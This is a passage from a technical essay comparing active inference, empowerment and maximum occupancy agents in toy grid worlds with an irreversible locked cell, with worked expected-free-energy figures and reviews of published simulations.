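| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 46.05 | Enter |

The agent enters exactly when p > (1 − p)/3, or p > 1/4. If it waits for a while and then enters, its total is a weighted average of the other two totals, so it is never lower than the smaller one.

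The discount factor does not affect this threshold. At 0.99, every cost in the table would be ten times as large, but the choices would be the same. Giving the future more weight therefore does not make an active inference agent more reluctant to enter G, whereas an empowerment agent with a longer horizon turned back from the 16-cell annex.

The lock on the door does not affect the threshold either. If the agent could leave G, it would still enter and stay whenever p exceeded 1/4, with the same expected free energy. The lock matters only when the agent would want to leave, in which case it makes the agent more careful about entering. At p = 0.01, visiting an unlocked cell once and returning to the hall would give an expected free energy of 14.6, compared with 46 for the locked cell.

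Losing access to other locations can count against entering G if the agent's preferences change over time. Suppose the agent's prior gives G a probability of 0.97 for five steps and then gives room A 0.97, with each of the other locations at 0.01 throughout. Entering G would have an expected free energy of 27.3, because the agent could not get to A later. Going to A immediately and waiting there has a lower expected free energy, 19.0, so the agent stays out of G. If it preferred G for seven steps or more, it would enter. The loss of A affects the decision only because the prior favors A later, so losing access to B would have no effect.

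Many simulations use a programming shortcut that can also change the agent's choice. They end the episode when the agent reaches a terminal state and count nothing afterwards. Since −ln P is never negative, an agent whose preferences add up to one normally incurs a penalty at every step, and ending the episode early avoids the remaining penalties. At p = 0.01, entering G would add a single penalty of 4.6, compared with a total of 11.1 for staying out, so the agent would enter G even though its preference for every other room is 33 times as high.

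### Matching and maximizing

An agent with p = 0.3 enters G at once and never leaves, although its spread-out preference prior might suggest that it would spend only about 30% of its time there.

The agent calculates risk separately at each step, so being in one state now doesn't lower the risk of being in another at the next step. The plan with the lowest risk is to go to the state with the highest preference and stay there. The agent maximizes its log preference at each step, although the formula looks as if it would make the agent match the preferred distribution over time.

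Suppose there are 99 rooms outside G, all equally preferred and within one step of the hall. The threshold for entering G then falls to 1/100. At p = 0.02, the agent enters the cell for good, even though 98% of its preference is for being elsewhere, because each of the other rooms has a preference of just under 0.01. If the total preference for being outside stays the same, adding rooms makes the agent more willing to lose access to all of them. Adding rooms has the opposite effect on an empowerment agent, because it raises the hall's empowerment.

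*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) reports the same concentration on one state in a simulated grid of rooms. The agent had a nearly uniform prior that was very slightly higher at a food source. It ended up occupying the food source, since even a tiny difference in preference is enough to decide between locations that are otherwise equally preferred.

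Randomizing its actions would not help the agent match its prior. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' definition, the agent scores each plan, or sequence of actions, separately and then averages the scores. Lower scores are better, and an average is never lower than the lowest score in it, so a mixture of plans can't do better than the best single plan. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023) report in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* that some recent forms of active inference provably collapse to a deterministic policy, except where plans tie.

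Kiefer replies that this conclusion comes from considering expected free energy alone. In a fuller treatment, the agent also maximizes the entropy of its distribution over plans, so it chooses among them at random, with plans of lower expected free energy more likely. But this entropy does not measure how many different results the plans can produce. In the example world, the agent has four actions in G, as in the hall, so it has equally many plans in both places, even though every plan in G has the same result.

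Random choice can also make an irreversible mistake more likely. At p = 0.2, staying out of G has an expected free energy 2.9 nats lower than entering. Suppose the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(−expected free energy), assuming that it will act optimally afterwards. It then enters G on about 1.8% of its choices in the hall. It can revise any other choice at the next step, but it can't leave G, so if it keeps returning to the hall it will eventually end up there.

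An agent that did match its prior would not preserve its options either. Suppose it scored its random mixture of actions as a whole. With p = 0.3, it could enter G with probability 0.3, enter each of the other three locations with probability 0.233, and stay wherever it ended up. Its predictions would then match the prior at every step, giving zero risk, even though it had a 30% chance of being permanently locked in G.

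### When chance moves the agent

In a world with random transitions, a single plan can lead to several places, and the entropy of the predicted states reduces the risk. Suppose each of the three outer rooms has a lever that sends the agent to H, A or B with equal probability. The agent's predicted position then spreads over all three rooms, and each pull has a risk of −ln(1 − p), where 1 − p is the combined preference for those rooms. The agent prefers G only if p exceeds 1/2. At p = 0.3, the total risk is 3.6 for pulling the lever at every step and 12.0 for entering G, so the agent stays outside.

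The agent can also end up in G by repeatedly accepting a small chance of entering it. Suppose p is 0.01 and the only lever sends the agent to G 1% of the time and to each of the other locations 33% of the time. These probabilities match the prior exactly, so a pull has no immediate risk in the technical sense. Its only drawback is a 1% chance of accumulating 46 nats of risk in G. An agent that always pulls the lever expects a total of 3.8 nats, compared with 11.1 for standing still. It therefore keeps pulling, and has a 63% chance of being in G within 100 steps.

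The same agent is much more cautious when random transitions bring less variety. In the hall with the slippery floor, every attempt to stay, go left or go right has a probability p = 0.01 of sending the agent into G. The expected free energy is 13.8 for remaining in the hall and 11.4 for moving to a side room and staying there, so the agent leaves. An agent maximizing one-step empowerment, by contrast, prefers this hall to a safe one without a door. Expected free energy protects the agent better here because it includes the whole discounted future and a low preference for G.

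Noise in observations can shift the threshold in the other direction. Suppose a lamp in each outer room flickers at random, and the model treats the flicker as observation noise. Ambiguity then adds 0.69 nats to every step outside. If G has no lamp, the cell becomes more attractive because nothing unpredictable happens in it, and the agent enters whenever p exceeds 1/7.

### When the agent maximizes survival

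Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that, in a deterministic environment with an endless, discounted future, an active inference agent is equivalent to a reward maximizer that receives 1 in every non-absorbing state and 0 in absorbing ones. Such an agent would stay out of G whatever the value of p, which seems to contradict the table. But the proof, in the paper's supplement, includes an assumption about the preference prior that the main text omits.

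In a deterministic world, the expected free energy of an action that leads to state s′ is −ln P(s′) plus the discounted expected free energy of later actions. Minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing total discounted reward, where the reward for reaching s′ is ln P(s′), so the agent solves an ordinary reward problem.

The second step replaces ln P with rewards of 1 and 0. The supplement assumes that P is uniform over the non-absorbing states and far lower, but not zero, on the absorbing ones. At p = 0.01, the rewards in the example world are −1.11 outside G and −4.61 in G. Adding 4.61 to both and dividing by 3.50 turns them into 1 and 0. This leaves the ranking of plans unchanged if every plan runs forever.

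At p = 0.97, the same procedure gives a reward of 0 in the outer rooms and 1 in G. The agent is still a reward maximizer, but it now receives its reward for being in the absorbing state. The first step of the proof therefore holds for any prior with finite log preferences, while the second holds in the example world only if p is below 1/4.

The proof also assumes that the agent sees the state, knows the transitions and chooses the best action in each state it reaches. In a deterministic world, the preference for absorbing states need not be much lower than for other states, because any lower value gives the same choices after rescaling. But the preference must not be zero. If death is inevitable but can be postponed, a discounting agent with a finite penalty for death postpones it as long as possible. If P gives death zero probability, every plan has an infinite penalty, and the agent has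 no reason to prefer a long life to a short one.

Even an agent with the required prior avoids only the final states that the designer gave a low preference. Suppose a second one-way door leads from the hall to an empty alcove, and the designer, not realizing that the agent can't leave the alcove, gives it the same preference as H, A and B. The agent is then indifferent between staying in the alcove forever and remaining free to move among the three rooms. An empowerment agent would give the alcove a value of zero.

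### Where the avoidance of death comes from

One objection to active inference is that designers write survival into the prior and then present it as a result. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote contrast such priors with the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues introduced. A MOP agent maximizes the entropy of its future paths of actions and states:

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (H(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ))]

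The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is. The weight β determines how much the second counts, and is zero in many of the simulations. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) describes a terminal state, such as an empty battery, as one in which only a single action is available. Such a state produces no entropy, so the agent tries to avoid it even though nobody has assigned that state a low preference.

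The example world supports the complaint about active inference. When the designer changes only p, from 0.01 to 0.97, the agent switches from avoiding G to walking straight in. The rooms, the door and the actions stay the same.

Kiefer replies that MOP depends on a constraint similar to the one that is explicit in an active inference agent's preferences. MOP's designers introduce it implicitly when they divide the world into actions and states. The agent must have a repertoire of actions that it can lose, and the model must represent death as that loss.

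The example world is a good test of this argument because all four actions remain available in G, where they do nothing. When β is zero, a MOP agent can choose at random among four actions in every location, so each location, including G, is worth 10 ln 4, or 13.9 nats. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid G, and a quarter of its choices in the hall take it there. Removing three of the actions from the list for G, leaving only "stay", doesn't change what the agent can do in G, but it reduces G's value to zero and the chance of entering G at each choice in the hall to about one in 400,000.

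Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found a similar dependence when they compared MOP with an objective that rewards an agent for choosing actions as evenly as possible. This objective subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions from the entropy of the agent's choice. An absorbing state with one action then scores as well as a state with nine, and in their simulation the agent died very quickly. They present this as a reason to prefer MOP's absolute entropy, but it also shows that the agent's caution depends on how the objective adjusts for the number of available actions.

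A defender of MOP could answer that the number of actions is a fact about the body, since a dead animal can't walk. That is more objective than a made-up preference. But a robot's software can keep sending the same motor commands after its wheels come off, and the modeller still has to decide whether these count as several actions or one. Counting only actions that lead to different results would settle this for G, but the agent would then be using something close to empowerment.

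Kiefer's second argument is based on physics. MOP models treat death as a state with zero entropy, but a real organism falls apart when it dies, which increases the entropy of the whole system. He concludes that, other things being equal, death ought to attract a MOP agent unless its model separates the agent from its surroundings in advance.

This argument works only if β is greater than zero. In one example, G contains a screen that shows one of 16 patterns at random at each step. The pattern is part of the state, and "stay" is the only action in G. With β = 1, being in G is worth 10 ln 16, or 27.7 nats, while staying outside forever is worth at most 13.9 nats, so the agent prefers G. With β = 0, the screen has no effect and the agent stays out of G.

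If the designer divides the preference p equally among the 16 patterns, giving each p/16, the screen doesn't change an active inference agent's decision. The entropy of the patterns exactly offsets the lower preference for each one, so the penalty per step is still −ln p. The screen doesn't change the empowerment of G either, because the agent cannot influence the patterns.

Kiefer's reply is therefore convincing against the claim that MOP avoids death without built-in assumptions, but it does not remove the difference between active inference and empowerment. Kiefer describes empowerment as explicitly requiring that outcomes be controllable. In the example world, that requirement gives G a value of zero however many useless actions the designer lists. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept much of his account of MOP. They too say that the treatment of terminal states creates an implicit survival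 mechanism, and that designers can implement it by restricting these states to a single action.

### Endings the agent wants

A defender of active inference can also argue that an agent does nothing wrong by entering a final state it wants. Kiefer notes that an agent committed to a specific goal stops keeping its options open, and many worthwhile goals involve such a commitment. In the T-maze, for example, the agent can get the reward only by entering an arm it will never leave. An empowerment agent would stay out of both arms, just as it would never complete a taxi ride if delivery were final.

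At p = 0.97, the example world supports this defence. If the designer prefers G that strongly to the other three locations, an agent that stays in the hall to keep its options open fails at its task, accepting a penalty of 46 nats to preserve access to rooms that nobody wants it to visit.

The defence is weaker when the prior spreads its preference over many states. With 99 rooms outside, the agent enters G at a preference of 0.02. G is hard to call an outcome the agent wants when the same prior gives 0.98 to being outside. The designer may have meant that the agent should usually be outside and that it doesn't matter much where. To express this in a deterministic world, the designer would have to give G a lower preference than the best single room, and check this again whenever a change to the model divided the outside into more states.

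It also matters whether the prior is correct. Suppose the designer meant to give G a preference of 0.01 but entered 0.97 by mistake. Measured by the intended preferences, the agent loses 35 nats by entering. If the door did not lock and the designer corrected the prior after five steps, the agent would walk out and lose only 14.3. The lock adds 20.7 nats to the loss, but the agent's calculation leaves out this addition because it treats the prior as certain. The agent may have a reason to wait if it is uncertain about the world and expects a later observation to help, but the formula does not represent uncertainty about whether the designer chose the right preferences.

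## Recursive planning and the value of waiting

An agent that is uncertain about the world can gain by delaying an irreversible action until it knows more. It can account for this gain only if its plans let later actions depend on later observations, which plans in the usual form of active inference do not.

### Fixed plans and responsive plans

The usual active inference agent scores open-loop plans, which are fixed sequences of actions. After each action, it observes the result, updates its belief and plans again. It therefore uses new information once it arrives, but when it scores a plan, it ignores that it can choose later actions based on what it learns. At a junction, for example, it can score "read the map, then turn left" and "read the map, then turn right", but not "read the map, then turn whichever way the map shows".

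In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) propose a recursive alternative. The name comes from economics, where a sophisticated agent has beliefs about its own or other people's beliefs. For each action it could take next, the agent considers every observation that might follow and works out what it would then believe. It scores the actions it would be likely to take with that belief, and repeats this for later steps up to its planning horizon.

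Let b be the agent's current belief, o′ its next observation, and b′ the belief it will hold after that observation. The expected free energy of taking action a is

G(b, a) = −E[ln P(o′)] − I(S′; O′) + E[G(b′)]

The first two terms are the expected cost and the information gain of the next step. The last term averages the expected free energy of everything after that over the possible observations. To calculate it, the agent also averages over its own later choices:

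G(b′) = Σ Q(a′|b′) G(b′, a′)

Here Q(a′|b′) is the probability that the agent will choose a′ once it believes b′, and it is highest for actions with low expected free energy. Friston and colleagues write the immediate part as risk plus ambiguity. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) uses the version with information gain, which is easier to apply to the example below.

In the recursion, Q(a′|b′) lets the agent choose its second action based on what it observes after the first, whereas an open-loop plan fixes both actions in advance.

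### Two doors and a cue

Suppose an agent faces two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a good outcome with a penalty of 0, and the other to a bad outcome with a penalty of 4. The agent considers the doors equally likely to be the good one. It can also spend a step looking at a cue that shows which door is good, with a penalty of 3. The agent plans two steps ahead, and the penalty behind a door recurs at every step.

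These costs equal −ln P(o) plus a constant, which is the same at every step and so doesn't affect the comparison. A difference of 4 nats means that the agent's preference distribution, P(o), gives the good outcome about 55 times the probability of the bad one.

| Agent and plan | Cost of step 1 | Cost of step 2 | Information gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, door now | 2 | 2 | 0.69 + 0.69 | 2.61 |
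| Open-loop, cue first | 3 | 2 | 0.69 + 0.69 | 3.61 |
| Recursive, door now | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 3.31 |
| Recursive, cue first | 3 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.31 |

An agent that goes through a door immediately has even odds of a cost of 0 or 4 at each step, so its expected cost is 2 per step. It also learns which door was good, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The open-loop agent subtracts this gain twice because it scores both steps from its present belief, as if it would still be uncertain at the second step. Its total is 4 − 1.39 = 2.61.

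If the open-loop agent plans to look at the cue first, it must also decide in advance which door to take afterwards. That door still has an expected cost of 2, so the total is 5 − 1.39 = 3.61. The agent therefore goes through a door immediately. Counting the information only once would raise both totals by 0.69 and leave the choice unchanged.

The recursive agent anticipates that it will take the good door after seeing the cue. Its second step therefore adds nothing to the total for waiting, which is 3 − 0.69 = 2.31. The total for going through a door now is 4 − 0.69 = 3.31, so the agent waits. These figures assume that it always takes the better action. If it chose between the doors with probabilities proportional to e^(−G), it would still take the bad one 1.8% of the time after seeing the cue, and the total for waiting would be 2.38.

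The two agents choose differently because the second-step cost after the cue is 2 for the open-loop agent and 0 for the recursive agent. The open-loop agent therefore looks at the cue only if looking costs less than 2, while the recursive agent looks if it costs less than 4. The information gain doesn't contribute to this difference, since each agent subtracts the same amount from both of its plans.

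A longer horizon does not help the open-loop agent. Over ten steps, its expected cost before information gain is still lower for choosing a door immediately (20) than for looking at the cue first (21). The recursive agent's totals are 19.31 for the door and 2.31 for the cue, because it now expects to avoid nine more steps behind a possibly bad door.

The locks matter only to the recursive agent. If it could leave a bad outcome and reach the good one in a single step, trying a door would have a total of 2 − 0.69 = 1.31, lower than the total for looking at the cue, so it would try a door immediately. The locks add 2 nats to the total for trying a door, which makes waiting worthwhile. The open-loop agent's total is 2.61 with or without locks, because it can't plan to change doors only if the first one turns out to be bad.

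### Visiting the cue in the T-maze

Active inference agents often wait for information even without recursion. Friston and colleagues show this with a simulated rat in a T-maze where one arm holds a reward and the other holds a punishment, such as a foot shock. The rat makes two moves in each of 32 trials and cannot switch arms once it has entered one. The cue indicating which arm holds the reward is correct 95% of the time. The reward has a cost of −2 and the punishment a cost of 2.

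A recursive agent that planned both moves visited the cue first and then went to the arm it indicated. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left. The agent learned this and went straight there from trial 16. An agent that looked only one move ahead also began by visiting the cue, though with less confidence, and switched to the direct route at trial 10.

Information gain alone is enough here to make the agent visit the cue first. At even odds, the possible reward and punishment in an arm cancel out, so every first move has the same expected payoff. The cue is also more informative than a visit to an arm if the arm's payoff is partly random. The agent doesn't have to foresee how it will use the information, because it plans again after seeing the cue.

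The open-loop agent with the two doors would do the same if the cue cost 2 and each door gave its usual outcome only 95% of the time. Both plans would then have an expected cost of 4. The first step behind a door would provide 0.49 nats of information and the cue 0.69, so the agent would look at the cue first.

When Friston and colleagues removed information gain from the objective, the agent that looked one move ahead found the cue no more attractive than the centre, so it sometimes stayed there and learned nothing. They then restored information gain and gave the cue a penalty of 1. The cue is worth at most 0.69 nats to an agent that looks only one move ahead, so this agent stayed at the centre for good. It avoided every punishment but never got a reward. The recursive agent still visited the cue, then switched to the direct route at trial 12.

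These simulations show the benefit of looking two moves ahead, but they do not isolate the benefit of recursion, because the other agent looked only one move ahead. In the two-door example, both agents plan two moves ahead, so the difference between them comes from whether the second action can respond to the cue.

### What waiting is worth

Quasi-option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, and Claude Henry did so separately the same year. They studied irreversible decisions such as building on untouched land. A planner who compares only the expected benefits of building and preserving leaves out the chance to decide later with better information, and so builds too readily.

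In the two-door example, the second step has an expected cost of 2 without information and 0 with the cue, so the quasi-option value of keeping the choice open is 2. Looking at the cue costs 3, while a step behind a door has an expected cost of 2, so waiting adds a cost of 1. The net gain from waiting is 1, which is the difference between the recursive agent's two totals.

Waiting is worth something only if relevant information may arrive. If the cue were broken, the recursive agent's total for waiting would be 3 + 2 − 0.69 = 4.31, and it would go through a door immediately. If the cue pointed to the right door with probability r, the second step would add 4(1 − r) to the total, so waiting would be better than choosing a door immediately only if r were above 75%.

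Unlike the economists' calculation, active inference rewards information gain about any hidden state, whether or not the information affects a decision. Suppose the cue reveals nothing about the doors but shows which of 16 equally likely patterns hangs in a distant room. Seeing any of the patterns has a cost of 3, and the information gain is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Looking and then choosing a door blindly has a total of 3 − 2.77 + 2 − 0.69 = 1.53, compared with 3.31 for choosing a door now. The agent prefers the lower total, so it delays its choice to look at a pattern that can't improve that choice.

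Curiosity can also make an agent avoid a trap for a while. In another simulation by Friston and colleagues, a rat with no preferred location explored a maze of 64 cells without knowing which ones would give it a shock. It visited nearly every cell in 64 moves, because each visit made a cell less informative and so less attractive. If one of the cells had been a trap, entering it would have ended the rat's exploration, so a recursive agent would have had a reason to visit other unfamiliar cells first. This reason would disappear once the rat had little left to learn outside the trap.

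### From tree search to a Bellman equation

The recursion searches a tree that branches for each possible action and then for each possible observation. With five actions and four observations, a search five steps deep has 3.2 million branches.

Planning depth matters even when the agent has nothing to learn. Friston and colleagues placed a simulated rat in the maze of 64 cells, told it which cells gave shocks, and gave it a preference for being near the centre. When the rat planned up to three steps ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier of shock cells near its target. When it planned four steps ahead, it accepted moves away from the centre and reached it by the shortest route, in eight moves.

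To make deep searches feasible, Friston and colleagues stop following a branch when the probability of its action or observation falls below 1/16. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) points out that the agent may miss preferred observations deeper in the tree, so the shortcut does not guarantee the best policy. The agent could miss lasting losses in the same way. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of sending the agent to cell G, and G has a preference of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties in G total 46 nats, which should add 2.3 nats to the action's expected free energy. An agent that stops searching after the first step in G adds only 0.23 nats.

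Mylonas and Moreno-Bote replace the tree search with a Bellman equation. In their version, the agent sees part of the state, s, and has a belief b about the hidden part, h. The expected free energy of an action is

G(s, b, a) = E[ln Q(s′|s, b, a) − ln P(s′) − ln p(o′|s′, h′)] + γE[G(s′, b′)]

where Q(s′|s, b, a) is the agent's prediction of the next visible state. The first two terms inside the brackets give the risk, and the third gives the ambiguity. The expected free energy of the current situation averages over the agent's actions:

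G(s, b) = Σ π(a|s, b) G(s, b, a)

Each action's probability π is proportional to e^(−dG), where d is the inverse temperature. As d grows, the average approaches the minimum over actions.

The equation has G on both sides, so Mylonas and Moreno-Bote solve it by value iteration. They begin with the same guess for every situation, calculate the right-hand side and use the results as the next guess. They stop when no value changes by more than 0.01, which takes 300 to 400 rounds. Beliefs are continuous, so the program stores values only for probabilities in steps of 0.1 and interpolates between them. In their grid world with two uncertain food sources, this gives about 94,000 combinations of position, energy and belief.

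Each round extends the plan by one step, so the computation grows in proportion to the depth of the plan, while the tree grows exponentially. The program does all this work before the agent starts to act and produces a fixed rule that gives the agent's action probabilities in every situation, so the agent never has to plan again. Unlikely branches remain in the calculation, including those that lead to a final state.

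Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that the discount factor guarantees a single solution. This is a standard result for an agent that always takes the action with the lowest expected free energy. The usual proof does not apply to an agent that chooses at random by the rule above, because a change in one action's score also changes how often the agent picks the other actions. The average score can therefore change by more than that one score did.

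### When recursion gives the best plan

A policy is Bellman-optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove when active inference meets this standard. They give each state a preference proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward, and let β grow without limit, so all the preference ends up on the states with the highest reward. They also assume the agent knows the transition probabilities.

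Under these conditions, the standard scheme is Bellman-optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not generally when it plans further ahead. The recursive scheme is optimal for any finite horizon. It works like backward induction, in which a planner finds the best last action for each state, then the best action before it, and so on back to the present. If the state is partly hidden, the result also requires exact beliefs. The published version of sophisticated inference uses approximations, so Da Costa and colleagues say its performance will depend on how accurate the approximations are.

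The two-door example shows why the standard scheme fails. Multiplying all the costs by a large number makes the information gain negligible in comparison. The open-loop agent still goes through a door at once, with an expected cost of 4 units, while the recursive agent's expected cost is 3.

Da Costa and colleagues trace the failure to how the standard scheme evaluates a first action. It adds up e^(−G) over every sequence that begins with that action, including sequences the agent would never follow. In the example world with hall H, suppose location G has a preference of 0.01 and the three other locations have 0.33 each. With a two-step horizon, the standard scheme gives a probability of about 36% to going left, 36% to going right and 27% to staying in the hall. Staying gets less because one of the four actions available from the hall on the next move is entering location G. A recursive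 agent that always takes the best action rates the three first actions equally, because its evaluation assumes it won't enter location G next.

In a deterministic, fully observed world, the best sequence dominates the sum as β grows, so this difference disappears unless sequences tie for best. The standard scheme fails only when chance or hidden information gives the agent something to respond to.

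Da Costa and colleagues add that if several actions give the same maximum reward, the recursive agent picks those with the highest entropy of future states, which they describe as keeping options open. But entropy also increases when an action sends the agent at random to one of several places it can't leave. Suppose an agent can either stay in a room or pull a lever that sends it at random to one of two locked cells, and all three places give the same reward. Pulling the lever adds 0.69 nats of entropy and staying adds none, so this rule favors the lever.

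### When there is nothing left to learn

In the example world, the recursive agent has no reason to wait. It knows where each action leads and always sees its location, so it learns nothing new from its next observation. The recursion averages over only one possible observation for each action, so it gives the same total as the corresponding fixed plan. If G has a preference of 0.3, the recursive agent enters at once, just as the agent that ignored observations did.

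Bellman optimality doesn't prevent this, since it measures only how well the agent collects the specified reward. If G has the highest reward, the optimal policy is to enter G as soon as possible.

Recursive planning therefore preserves options as means to what the agent prefers. The agent keeps a door open when it expects to learn something that could affect whether it wants to go through. Once it is certain of its model and its preferences, it values access to the other rooms only if it expects to use them. The recursion gives no weight to what a designer or anyone else might later want from those rooms.

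A designer could give the agent a reason to wait by treating the desirability of G as a hidden state. If the agent thought G was equally likely to have a cost of 0 or 4 and expected a reliable message about which, it would face much the same choice as with the two doors. The designer would have to include both the uncertainty and the message in the model. If the agent expected no message, uncertainty about G would give waiting no quasi-option value.

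### Empowerment with feedback

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that a state's standard empowerment, unlike its expected free energy, can't be calculated recursively from the values of neighbouring states. The program instead lists every n-step sequence and solves a separate maximization problem for each state.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, keep this separate calculation for each state but let the actions within it respond to feedback. Their measure, process empowerment, considers policies in which each action can depend on the states and actions so far:

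E(s) = max I(Sₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, A₀, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The agent starts in s, and the maximum runs over all such policies. Process and open-loop empowerment are equal in a deterministic world, because an agent that knows its own actions can predict every state they lead to.

They can differ sharply when chance could send the agent into a state it cannot leave. Tiomkin and colleagues simulate a windy bridge three steps long, with water on both sides. An agent that falls in cannot get out, so empowerment in the water is zero. The far side is an open area with many reachable states. Each move goes as intended with probability 1 − α and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell.

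Open-loop empowerment falls as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge, because many fixed action sequences would end in the water if the wind disturbed them. A greedy agent therefore stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge because the agent can correct for the wind, so a greedy agent using this measure crosses. The gap between the two measures grows with the noise. Tiomkin and colleagues note that open-loop empowerment has still worked well in many other settings.

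Crossing the bridge is risky even when empowerment is higher on the far side. At the noise level shown, α = 0.3, each move on a bridge one cell wide would have a 15% chance of ending in the water. Crossing takes at least three such moves, so the total risk would be at least 39%. Feedback can't help an agent that has already fallen in. The agent still chooses its real actions by comparing neighbouring states rather than by planning the whole crossing.

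The formula also counts some variation the agent does not control. Suppose a platform drops the agent at random into one of 32 locked cells, whatever the agent does. The agent's cell after one step predicts exactly where it will be after two, so two-step process empowerment on the platform is 5 bits, while open-loop empowerment is zero. If the platform were next to hall H, where process empowerment would be about 2.3 bits, an agent maximizing process empowerment would step onto it. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the effects of random events as well as the agent's actions. They describe a variant that would exclude the effects of random events, but they use the original because their algorithm can compute it.

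Feedback gives an empowerment agent some control in the two-door example. With a fixed sequence of actions, it has even odds of the good or the bad outcome whatever it does. If it can look at the cue before choosing, it can bring about either outcome. But being able to reach the bad outcome adds as much to its empowerment as being able to reach the good one, and its empowerment is zero once it is behind either door. An agent that maximizes the empowerment of its next state would therefore stay outside both doors, even after the cue had shown it which one was good. The recursive active inference agent looks at the cue and then goes through the good door.

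## Simulations of both agents in worlds with terminal states

In most published simulations that compare empowerment agents with active inference agents, the terminal state is starvation or a fall from which the agent can't recover. The researchers who developed the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) ran most of these simulations and included a MOP agent for comparison.

### The third agent

A MOP agent tries to keep its actions as varied as possible over its whole future. When β, the weight on unpredictable results, is zero, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the expected value of the next state. It therefore spreads its choices over all actions with a high V and almost never takes one with a much lower V.

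In a terminal state the agent has only one action, "stay", so V is zero. The most a MOP agent can lose by dying is therefore the maximum V of a living state, which depends on the number of actions and the discount factor. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.99, this maximum is 100 ln 5, or 161 nats.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show how such an agent weighs one danger against another. A simulated mouse has to leave its home to eat, and a cat chases it. The mouse dies if it starves or is in the same cell as the cat. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, and risked capture to reach the food when it was close to starving. It also lured the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent with a simple reward for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time.

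### Starvation in four rooms

Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz first compared the three agents in 2023, in a grid world and a balancing task. They found the empowerment and active inference agents both kept to a small set of states and actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues published fuller results the following year.

The grid world has four rooms of 25 cells each, and small openings connect neighbouring rooms. Each room has food in the corner furthest from its openings. The agent can hold up to 100 units of energy and uses one at every step, and at zero it can never move again. Location and energy define 10,504 states. In episodes of 50,000 steps, the MOP agent entered all four rooms, and it visited every cell unless the food provided little energy.

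The empowerment agent started with 30 units of energy in the centre of a room and measured its empowerment over five steps. It preferred the centre, from which it could reach many different states. When its energy ran low, it went to the food and then returned to the centre. It repeated this trip indefinitely.

This agent was not instructed to avoid starving. Its empowerment fell when it had energy for fewer than five steps, because it could no longer reach as many cells. The drop came early enough for the agent to reach food because the centre of a room is only two diagonal moves from it. If the nearest food had been six moves away, five-step empowerment would have stayed the same until the agent had too little energy to get there.

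The active inference agent planned 200 steps ahead, took one action and then planned again, which is called a receding horizon. It settled at a food source because it had a very slight preference for it. An agent that stays at a food source never starves, whether or not its prior also gives death a low preference, so this experiment doesn't test how strong an aversion to death the agent needs.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also removed this preference. The agent then tried only to survive, and its behaviour became more varied because it chose at random among many equally rated safe plans.

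### Keeping a pole upright

In the balancing task, known as the cart-pole, a pole swings freely from a cart on a short track. The agent can push the cart gently or hard in either direction, or do nothing. The agent enters an absorbing state if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of the track.

The empowerment agent looked three actions ahead, holding each for ten time steps, which covers 0.6 seconds of simulated time. It kept the pole close to upright. A small push can send a balanced pole either way, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that this unstable position has the highest empowerment. The agent had to keep correcting the pole to hold it there. The only randomness in its behaviour came from errors in the estimate of empowerment, so a more precise estimate would have made it more predictable.

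The active inference agent planned 200 time steps ahead, or four seconds. Its prior was uniform over all states in which the pole was up and the cart was on the track, and lower for the absorbing states. Every plan that avoided the absorbing states for the full horizon therefore had the same expected free energy. The agent kept the pole away from large angles, and with a longer horizon it behaved more like a simple survival maximizer, as expected from the equivalence proof.

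The empowerment and active inference agents behaved similarly for different reasons. A balanced pole gives the empowerment agent the most control over where the pole goes next, while it is useful to the active inference agent because it is far from the states with a low preference.

The MOP agent kept the pole swinging from side to side, a motion that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. It came closer to failure than the other agents because it maximizes varied movement. In another version of the task, pushes on the right half of the track sometimes failed. A MOP agent with β above zero favored that half because the results there were less predictable, and for some settings this shortened its expected life considerably.

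Cell G, which had a random screen, attracted a MOP agent in the same way. In a version of the four-room world where one room moved the agent at random, a higher discount factor made that room less attractive because the agent gave more weight to being unable to reach food reliably.

### Two uncertain food sources

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested all three agents in a world where, unlike in the four-room world, the agent does not always know where to find food. The world is a 25-cell grid with food sources in two opposite corners. A full source has an 80% chance of still being full at the next step, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent learns whether a source is full only by standing on it. Elsewhere, its readings are random.

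The agent holds up to 30 units of energy, loses one at each step and gains 15 whenever it is on a full source. It dies when its energy reaches zero. The active inference agent's prior is uniform over locations and energy levels, except for a low preference for zero energy.

The active inference agent went to one source and stayed there. The empowerment agent also settled near one source but moved around it somewhat. The sources are eight moves apart, so the empowerment agent's five-step measure could not include both. The MOP agent moved back and forth between the two.

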